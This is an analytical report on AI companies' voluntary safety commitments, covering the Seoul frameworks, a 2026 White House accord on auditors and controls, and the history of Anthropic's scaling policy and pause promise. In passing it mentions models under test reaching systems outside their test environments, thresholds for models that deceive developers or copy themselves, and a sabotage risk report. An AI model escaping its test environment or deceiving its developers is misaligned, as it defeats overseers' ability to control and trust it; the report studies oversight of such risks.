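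Yes-or-no questions also require judgment. The two researchers who scored the White House commitments initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6 percent. If each had awarded points at random about half the time, they would have agreed on about 50 percent, so their agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect. They disagreed on about seven indicators per company, while only one point separates OpenAI from Anthropic. The gap between OpenAI and Apple is far too large to result from such disagreements, but they could easily have changed the order of the top four. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording, which the White House and the companies could have avoided.

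Another objection to the index is that its publisher campaigns on the issues it grades. The Future of Life Institute lists the index on its website alongside projects such as the Pro-Human AI Declaration. In October 2025 the institute issued a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. One of the index's indicators now records whether each company has endorsed that statement.

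Another indicator covers how companies engage with proposed safety laws, and the December edition advised OpenAI and Google DeepMind to lobby less against state regulation. A company that sincerely thinks a particular law is bad could lose marks for opposing it. The panel also includes the president of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

The superintelligence statement probably has little effect on the results. It is one of ten indicators in one of six domains, so with equal weights it would account for a sixtieth of the total, or at most 0.07 points. That could have restored OpenAI's C+ in July, but it could not explain why Mistral scored 2.33 points below Anthropic. Individual reviewers may have given the statement more weight, but outsiders cannot check this because the grades are confidential. If the institute stopped grading companies on their support for its own statement,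 it would lose very little information and avoid an easy criticism.

### What happened to AI Lab Watch

The website AI Lab Watch, a project of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, had a page listing companies' commitments. Wang and colleagues cite the page as earlier work on assessing AI companies. Other scorekeepers relied on the site. For example, the Future of Life Institute used the site's record of companies' safety research as evidence for its grades on existential safety.

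Both editions of the index date the site's most recent update to 15 September 2025. Stein-Perlman's other site, AI Safety Claims, was last updated two weeks earlier. The institute's staff had to add newer research to the record themselves. By July 2026 the commitments page was at least nine months out of date, so it could not have included Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy.

The study of the White House commitments also depended on a few people's circumstances. One of its four authors had a university fellowship, and another had taken a government job by the time the paper appeared. The administration that obtained the commitments has left office, and its announcement is now on an archive site.

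## Deadlines agreed with governments: Seoul in 2024 and Washington in 2026

The White House commitments of 2023 had no due date, so the researchers who scored them had to choose a cut-off. Two later agreements set deadlines. In Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks before a summit the following February. In Washington in December 2026, six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

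### What the companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments, joint hosts of an AI summit, announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) from China.

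Each company agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", according to the text reproduced in the forum post *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*. The framework had to cover how the company would assess these risks, at what thresholds it would consider them intolerable, and how it would keep its models below those thresholds. In the extreme case, a company that could not keep a model below the thresholds would not develop or deploy it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, the companies put off setting the thresholds until the French summit.

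The companies' deadline for keeping their promise was the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. That gave them just under nine months.

An earlier promise with no published deadline had gone less well. At the first summit, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). When Computer Weekly asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough, the government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

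The Seoul signatories also promised to explain publicly any change in their approach and their reasons for it. Outsiders had no such explanation when Google DeepMind dropped the "2x" example from one of its thresholds.

### What they delivered

The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, published its Seoul Commitment Tracker nine days after the deadline. It checked whether each company had publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment, and gave letter grades. The Midas Project (2025) judged that ten of the sixteen companies had fallen short, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

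This test is stricter than checking whether a company had published a policy. Meta released a framework a week before the summit and still failed, because The Midas Project did not think it covered everything Meta had promised. In its tracker, The Midas Project also found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. It did credit many of the published policies, including those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously or deceive their developers.

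By December 2025, METR's survey listed twelve frameworks, ten from the original sixteen signatories and two from companies outside that group, Nvidia and the coding company Magic. The survey records which of nine common elements each framework contains, such as capability thresholds, protection for model weights, and conditions for halting a release. The following breakdown sorts the original signatories by these elements.

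| Elements in the framework, out of nine | Original Seoul signatories, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Nine | Anthropic, Google, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Eight | Amazon |
| Six | xAI |
| Five | Naver |
| Four | Cohere |
| No framework listed | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

Together, the two counts suggest that six companies delivered in full by the deadline, four delivered late or in part, and six had still delivered nothing ten months later.

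Some of the gaps were in things the companies had specifically promised. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI set no conditions for halting development, and Cohere and Naver set no capability thresholds either. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the risks Cohere's framework covers include malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination. These are real problems for Cohere's business customers, but they are not obviously the severe risks the governments had in mind.

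A framework can also include an element in weak form. METR counts xAI's framework among those with capability thresholds, but xAI introduces them as measures that it "may utilize" to manage the safety of its models. Because this wording doesn't commit xAI to using the thresholds, it would be hard to show that the company had broken its word.

### xAI's second deadline

xAI published only a draft around the time of the Paris summit. TechCrunch reported that the draft applied to unspecified future models "not currently in development", and that xAI had not explained how it would identify and carry out measures to reduce risks, which was a central part of the Seoul promise.

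In the draft, xAI promised a revised version within three months. The Midas Project put the due date at 10 May 2025 and pointed out a few days later that it had passed. xAI had not acknowledged the missed date on its official channels. It published the finished framework that August, about three months late.

The company produced an incomplete document for the deadline it shared with fifteen others, then missed its own deadline of 10 May. One case can't prove that shared deadlines work better, but on 10 May no summit was taking place, no other company had anything due, and few people had a reason to check. The missed deadline might have gone unnoticed if a small nonprofit hadn't been tracking it.

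### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google already had a framework when it signed in Seoul, so it had little trouble with the February deadline. Its dispute was over its obligations to the public when it released a particular model.

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model and its safety tests. Google explained that the release was experimental. It published a short card in mid-April, about three weeks after people started using the model, and critics complained that it contained too little about safety testing.

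In August 2025, Time magazine reported that sixty British parliamentarians had signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that its models underwent rigorous safety checks, including by Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and other outside testers.

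Both sides had a case. The Seoul signatories had promised to be open about how they put their frameworks into practice, and test results lose most of their use if they are published after the public has the model. But the companies had set no deadline for reporting on individual models and had allowed themselves to withhold some sensitive information. Google's reply addressed a slightly different issue, since a model can pass rigorous checks that the public hears about only later.

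The label "experimental" is a weak defense for Google, because the company chose it and the public could use the model regardless. If the signatories had agreed to publish a model card on the day anyone outside the company could use a model, there would have been no dispute.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and company president Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Elon Musk signed for xAI, which now belongs to his rocket company SpaceX.

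The companies largely wrote the Accord themselves. Zuckerberg proposed the idea and circulated the draft, and Huang gathered support, according to Semafor and Politico reports summarised in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but their companies, which had both signed in Seoul, did not sign the Accord.

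The signatories agreed to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop them from hacking into systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
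- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

The design is more specific than most of what the companies promised in 2023. The passage on hacking also responds to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had each disclosed, in which models under test reached systems outside their test environments. But the Accord had no timetable or penalties, and Zuckerberg told reporters that it was "a start".

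The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in mid-October with a 120-day clock and told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It met the six companies on 3 December and agreed dates with them. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five steps. The right-hand column below adds what these steps leave open.

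| Due date | Step | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the audit must end, and whether the public will see the result |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | How soon the controls must be working |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | How demanding the standards must be |
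| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | What happens if the committee does not meet |

The last step, the board review, is worded more weakly than the rest. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agree to form the team and hire the auditor, and they commit to the minimum standards. For the board review, they only "will aim to" have a committee meet, so a company whose committee never meets could truthfully say it had aimed to hold the meeting.

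The order of the steps is also odd, because the auditors must be in place a month before the companies need to have the standards they will be audited against. One reasonable defence is that an auditor who arrives early could help spot weak standards before the company adopts them. But an auditor who helps write the standards is less independent when later judging the company by them.

### Who sets the standards and what a miss would cost

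The companies set the standards themselves. In September they agreed to meet regularly and update safety standards and best practices as their models improve. The January deadline is for "minimum internal standards", which each company could satisfy with a modest document of its own. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that communication with the task force will run through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor.

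One can argue for this arrangement because the companies know more than the government about how their models fail, and because a standard that six competitors work out together could be in use long before Congress passes a law. But companies that write their own test have a reason to write one they can pass. The Seoul frameworks had this problem, since each company chose its own thresholds and The Midas Project found them all vague.

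The Accord's signatories face no penalty for missing a date. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The task force has warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but it has not attached a sanction to the Accord's dates. The signatories accepted that it might make sense over time "to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). A company that ignored the dates would strengthen the case for such a law, which may be the most serious consequence it faces.

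The other incentive to meet the deadlines is to avoid embarrassment. The White House published the dates under its own name, and a company without an auditor on 1 January will have broken a promise it made to the administration's task force four weeks earlier. However, the roadmap is the only step due in December that involves a public announcement. If a company does not name its auditor, outsiders may have to take its word that it has hired one.

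### The Paris Call

Ten companies and six countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, but it sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, France and Canada, support outside testing of models "where appropriate" and agree to share warnings about serious incidents (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026).

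The warnings are a conditional commitment, so someone could check them after an incident, if the incident became public. The promise of outside testing is much harder to check, because a company that has arranged no tests by 2028 could say that none had yet been appropriate. Under the Washington Accord, the same company would at least have to say on 1 January 2027 whether it had an auditor, or decline to answer.

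Unlike the Accord, the Paris Call has the backing of several governments, which could add dates later. The Accord itself had no dates for its first nine weeks.

### Publication and quality

The Seoul deadline very probably caused companies to publish safety frameworks. METR's first survey, in August 2024, covered three frameworks, and by December 2025 there were twelve. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon released their first ones in the ten days before the summit or as it opened. Three competitors are unlikely to have finished in the same ten days by coincidence, though they might have published eventually anyway, because governments were preparing laws that would require frameworks.

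A common date also made checking easier. The Midas Project could grade sixteen companies at once without arguing with any of them about whether its promise was due, and journalists could report the results as a single story. But companies could miss the deadline with little discomfort, because ten fell short together, so none stood out, and neither host government had attached a penalty.

The deadline did much less to improve quality. A company can publish a document on time whatever it contains, and the sixteen had not agreed on how specific their thresholds had to be or who would judge them. The best grade was a B-. Perhaps nine months was too short for companies with no earlier framework to do better, and if so, it was sensible to ask for a first version. But the signatories had set no date for a better second version, and xAI, the only company known to have set itself such a date, missed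 it.

Publishing a framework also did not keep it in force. In December 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI each had a framework with all nine of METR's elements. By July 2026, according to the AI Safety Index, all four had weakened or voided their pledges to pause. They had already met the Seoul deadline, though Meta had done so imperfectly, and nothing further was due.

The six companies in Washington have accepted another deadline that they can meet without ensuring a good audit. Signing a contract with an auditor takes a few weeks, but the quality of the audit depends on what the auditor can see, how long it has and whether it can report without interference. None of the developers that Stelling and colleagues graded had promised auditors this access, time and independence. The task force could improve the Accord considerably by setting a date for the first audit reports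 and requiring the companies to publish them, with cuts only for security.

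## Anthropic's promise to pause, from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's best-known promise had no due date, unlike the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul and the auditors they promised in Washington. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing more capable models if its safeguards fell behind them. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, having never announced a pause under it. Anthropic has kept the old versions of its policy online and logged its reasons for many of the changes, so outsiders can trace how the wording of the promise changed.

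### The promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) organised version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it based loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous materials. It classified Claude 2, its model at the time, as ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

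Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. It had to have protections against theft ready before it trained an ASL-3 model, and protections against misuse ready before it released one. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of a policy it was adopting unilaterally.

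A pause does little good if the company notices the danger too late, so Anthropic also set a testing schedule. It measured progress in effective compute, roughly the computing power that a model would have needed without any improvements in training methods. It would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months, using tests designed to trigger at one-sixth of the level at which a model would become dangerous. If that level were 600 units, the tests should trigger at 100. A model just below the trigger, at 99 units, would be tested again by 396, well before it reached 600.

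If a model triggered the tests before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. It could resume with better tests if the old ones had been too cautious. If the model really was close to the next level, Anthropic would not resume training until the protections against theft were in place.

Anthropic promised to define the ASL-4 capabilities and tests before it first trained an ASL-3 model, and to define each later level before training a model at the level below it. It did not try to define every level at once because nobody had yet built the systems that the higher levels described. Without the promise, it could have reached ASL-3 with no rule for when to stop next.

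Anthropic could revise any of this with its board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who choose some of its directors, but it had to publish changes before acting on them. It led readers to expect small changes, saying it expected most to be incremental and mentioning a "substantial loosening" only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In a footnote, it ruled out using ordinary competitors as an excuse: if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

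### The shortfalls of the first year

Version 2.0 followed in October 2024. In its public log of updates, Anthropic disclosed four ways it had fallen short of the original rules.

| Shortfall | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|
| It finished its latest tests three days after the three-month limit | It extended the interval to six months |
| It replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without amending the policy, as the old wording arguably required | It clarified the wording |
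| Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts | It began to track these gaps |
| It had not designed its tests in one field to establish the sixfold margin | It replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates |

Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. The three-day delay certainly did, but the last two affected whether the tests could give a warning in time. If the true margin was threefold, the model in the example would become dangerous at 300 units, and the next test, at 396, would come too late. Anthropic replied that abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, and that nobody yet knew how to predict such a margin with confidence. Both points are reasonable, but the second means that in 2023 the company had promised a measurement it could not make.

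Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing these shortfalls, since outsiders could hardly have discovered any of them. But its remedy for the late tests was out of proportion to the problem, because it missed a deadline by three days and gave itself three more months. The company said that quarterly testing had forced teams to rush, and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance.

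Version 2.0 loosened other rules too. Anthropic replaced its fixed tests with a general requirement to show that a model was far enough from each threshold. Version 1.0 had called for a pause if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready. Under version 2.0, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until they were. Anthropic kept the underlying commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and added a threshold for models that can significantly speed up AI research.

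### Two changes before Claude Opus 4

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated ASL-3 protections. In the eight weeks before the release, it revised two promises that applied to such a model.

On 31 March Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level in advance, saying that dangerous abilities do not come grouped in neat levels. It promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The same update added thresholds beyond ASL-3, including one for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme, so Anthropic had kept at least part of its promise by the time it withdrew it.

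On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the range of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working under a state's influence, so the company no longer had to be able to stop a skilled employee from stealing a model's weights.

The changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasoning. The biological danger at ASL-3 comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and they are more likely to get one through a jailbreak (a technique for defeating a model's safeguards) than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights anyway. This reasoning is partly convincing, but one employee who posted the weights online would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model.

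Karnofsky, who was by then working on the policy at Anthropic, later described a disagreement among the staff over whether ASL-3 security was meant to stop such insiders. He thought stopping them was unrealistic in the time the company had. His account suggests that the approaching release played a part in the change, a factor that does not appear in the changelog. Under the old wording, Anthropic might have had to delay the model or admit that it needed interim measures.

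### What version 3.0 dropped and kept

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0 (2026), which no longer includes the promise to hold back any model whose risks the company cannot keep acceptably low. Anthropic now separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

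Anthropic's own commitments include keeping its existing ASL-3 protections. For more dangerous models, it recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that the models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. This would probably require security good enough to keep most state-backed attackers from stealing the weights. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic had previously presented some of these measures as unilateral commitments. Anthropic replaced the pause with a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated but non-binding goals, and with regular risk reports in which it defends its decisions to go ahead.

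Anthropic removed one requirement just as it was becoming relevant. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one. Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, so it was not avoiding the subject, but the old rule no longer required it to make such a case for the next model.

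Anthropic would still delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically accelerate research. If it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, it would wait until it could argue strongly that the risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. If it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model had good safeguards, it would wait until its own were at least as good. If a rival had a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to copy it, but not necessarily to delay.

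These promises do not cover a close race against a competitor with worse safeguards. In the second part of his review, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, considers this the most likely situation.

### Four amendments by July 2026

Anthropic amended the new policy four times between April and July. In version 3.1 it clarified that it remained free to pause in other situations, and in the July text it says that it "would strongly consider" doing so. Outsiders cannot see whether the company has considered a pause, so they could not tell if it broke this promise. Version 3.2 made a more substantial change, giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

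The threshold for accelerating AI research needed the most rewriting. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic explained that it meant doubling the pace at which AI itself improves. Anthropic illustrates the difference in version 3.4 with an example. If a normal year triples both computing power and algorithmic efficiency, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the pace means making two such gains in one year, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

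In July the company added that steady progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help. It also added that the threshold would be crossed if its models became able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The difficulty is real, but it also means that the company keeps redefining a trigger for its own obligations while its models get closer to meeting it.

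### Clauses about competitors

Even before 2026, Anthropic's policy allowed the company to relax its requirements in response to competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed this since April 2025, but the conditions differ.

| Policy | What has to happen | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe | Loosen its restrictions substantially, in consultation with governments |
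| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards, while acknowledging the overall risk and pressing the U.S. government to regulate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements, if it announces this, does not meaningfully add to the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival |
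| Anthropic, 2026 | Nothing | Go ahead without the industry-wide safeguards, unless it has a clear lead or its rivals are demonstrably careful |

OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's 2024 clause, because it applies only after a rival has released something and it sets a minimum for OpenAI's safeguards. But that minimum falls with the rival's safeguards. After one careless release, OpenAI might lower its safeguards to just above the careless company's, and a third developer with a similar clause could then cite OpenAI to justify lowering its own. Under both clauses, the company that wants to relax its safeguards decides whether the conditions are met.

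Version 3.0 also reversed Anthropic's default. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if competitors did not match them, and now starts from weaker ones that it will raise if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic expects that it will often know too little about its rivals to tell whether either condition is met. In those cases the weaker safeguards now stay in place, whereas the old policy would have kept the stronger ones.

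### The case for dropping the promise

Anthropic justifies version 3.0 as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, denied that the change was a U-turn. He told Time that stopping would not help anyone, and that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

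Karnofsky led the rewrite and had pushed for it since February 2025. He says he mainly wanted to correct design flaws in the old policy, and that neither high risk from current models nor a new realisation that strong regulation was unlikely prompted the change. He had hoped such policies would push companies to improve their safeguards and give regulators something to copy, and a voluntary pause by one company was never a main aim.

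By Karnofsky's account, the old policy worked well when a target was ambitious but achievable. Anthropic made its models much harder to jailbreak for help with biological weapons because the policy required it, and many teams had to cooperate to do it. The next level seemed to require protection against state-backed thieves, perhaps within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that without stopping development, possibly for years, so the requirement did not give anyone a practical plan.

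He also thinks the pause commitment made honest assessment harder. Finding that a model had crossed the next threshold could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, so staff felt enormous pressure to find that it had not. He felt this pressure himself, though he does not believe they made any unreasonable calls.

Karnofsky's other main argument is that a company can end up in a "grey zone", where it can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the biological risk was low. More than nine months later, after considerable research, it still could not show that the risk was high. A company that paused then would have little evidence to convince anyone else, and Karnofsky expects it would look alarmist while its competitors gained ground. He can imagine situations in which a company should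 pause alone, but doubts that anyone can define them well enough in advance to make a commitment.

### The case that Anthropic broke its word

The critics complain that people relied on Anthropic's promise and that Anthropic benefited from their reliance. Few of them think the company should have paused merely because it once said it would. In the first part of his review, Mowshowitz welcomes Anthropic's honesty in announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking the rule.

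There is good evidence that Anthropic encouraged people to read its policy as a promise to pause. When a critic wrote that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read it. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy drew clear lines, which could still move. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, says its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them like Ulysses to the mast. Habryka regards the old policy as unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants the company held accountable for making the promise.

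Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic, argues that Anthropic and its staff used the promise to dismiss objections, to recruit people who cared about safety and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider binding rules. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3.0, partly agrees, accepting that the policy played some role in recruitment. He also accepts that much of the original text and many employees' statements made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were. He calls this poor judgement that deserves criticism, and counts himself among those responsible. He disagrees about regulation, because he thinks the aim was to show that such commitments worked so that governments could write them into law.

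The policy texts support both sides to some extent. Anthropic reserved the right to revise everything, and version 2.0, from 2024, had an explicit clause about competitors. But that clause applied only if a rival had created a serious risk or was about to. In version 3.0, Anthropic concedes that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The company therefore did not use the exception, but removed the rule that the exception applied to.

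Mowshowitz separately objects that the new policy contains no general test a model must pass before release, and that it leaves Anthropic to judge whether its own arguments for going ahead are strong enough. The policy also drops the promise to keep the company financially able to pause, so a pause might be impractical even if the leadership wanted one. Mowshowitz disputes Karnofsky's complaint that people treated the old commitments as unbreakable, because public anger at broken promises was the main thing enforcing them. On this view, "intends" would describe what Anthropic now offers more accurately than "commits".

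Chris Painter of METR liked the new emphasis on public reporting but told Time that, without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They compare three things Anthropic could have done. It could have kept the promise and paused, but by its own reasoning it would then have lost its place in safety research. It could have kept the promise and later used the exception, which would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly and add new forms of disclosure, as it did. They prefer this last option and point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

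They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Releasing one in breach of a pause commitment would have caused a scandal, but releasing one with a report in which Anthropic admits the risk is high and defends its decision probably won't. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added disclosure. And they argue that if Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for regulation than it has.

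The comparison leaves out some intermediate options, including a few that Williams and Freund themselves suggest. Anthropic could have promised to assign a minimum number of staff to its safety goals, or required its board to approve any release above a certain level of capability. Neither would have stopped the company from competing, and outsiders could have checked both fairly easily if Anthropic had published the staff numbers and board votes.

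### Telling a revision from an escape

When a company loosens a rule, outsiders can check the timing more easily than the reasons, because any company can offer a plausible reason and will usually know more about the rule than its critics do. Anthropic dropped the duty to define the next level seven weeks before it released a model that would have tested that duty, and narrowed the security standard eight days before the same release. It replaced its research threshold two weeks after admitting that it could barely rule out having crossed it.

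The timing looks bad, but it is hard to tell honest learning from evasion by the dates alone. Companies discover what is wrong with a rule when they try to apply it, which happens just before the rule takes effect. Karnofsky had also been arguing for the rewrite for a year.

A company that changes its rules only because it is learning should sometimes find them too lax and tighten them. Anthropic has made some changes of that kind, adding thresholds in 2024 and 2025 and giving the Trust new powers in 2026. However, the thresholds mattered mostly because crossing one could stop a model, and version 3.0 removed most of that consequence.

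Three procedural rules would make the difference easier to see. First, a company could apply a loosened rule only to models it starts training after publishing the change. Anthropic would then have had to hold Claude Opus 4 to the older security standard or say openly that the model did not meet it. Second, a company could keep reporting results under the old rule for a year. Readers would then know whether each new Anthropic model had crossed the threshold that version 3.0 abolished. Third, a company could announce that a promise is under serious review. According to Thomas, many Anthropic employees could follow discussions of something like version 3.0 from January 2025, while for another thirteen months job applicants and governments read a policy that still contained the pause commitment.

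Karnofsky would probably object that a waiting period can tie a company to a rule it already knows is harmful. This is a fair objection to the first of these rules, so the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have the power to waive the wait if it published its reasons. The objection does not apply to the other two rules, which would not have stopped Anthropic from training or releasing anything.

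## Anthropic's dated safety goals and how the company graded them

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause and began publishing safety goals with target dates. It set eight that month and added four more by the end of October. They appear on its Frontier Safety Roadmap web page, where Anthropic (2026) sorts most of them into security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company describes them as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and promises to grade its progress openly.

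Each goal has a target date, and Anthropic often states how confident it is of succeeding. It logs changes on the same page, with twelve entries between April and October. A separate archive, Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), gives the earlier wordings of goals that the company has finished or substantially changed, with the date and outcome of each.

The Roadmap is the closest existing thing to a prior-commitment scorecard, because it shows what became of old goals on the same page where Anthropic sets new ones. Unlike Anthropic's earlier page on its White House commitments, it also shows whether the company was late. The Roadmap covers only goals from February 2026 onwards, so it leaves out the older policy, including its promise to pause. Anthropic also gives no totals, so readers have to count the goals it has met.

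The archive seems accurate. Mowshowitz listed six of the eight original target dates when he reviewed the new policy, and all six match those in the archive. Anthropic also logged a correction to a date it had mistyped in the May version of the Roadmap.

### The twelve goals

| Goal as first worded, in brief | First target date | Logged changes | Outcome, according to Anthropic | What an outsider can verify |
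|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Set in February 2026** | | | | |
| Begin one to three "moonshot" security projects and set further goals for each | 1 April 2026 | None | Complete by 2 April | Anthropic named two projects and gave them dates |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data, then set new goals | 1 April 2026 | None | Report finished on 29 March, no new goal | Anthropic announced its decision in time, but the report is internal |
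| Publish ambitious policy proposals for managing AI risks globally | 1 July 2026 | None | Met by its Advanced AI Framework | The whole document |
| Uphold Claude's constitution through checks on training data and models | 1 October 2026 | Looser time limit for updating the public text, July | Retired on 19 October | The constitution and published test findings, but not the checks on training data |
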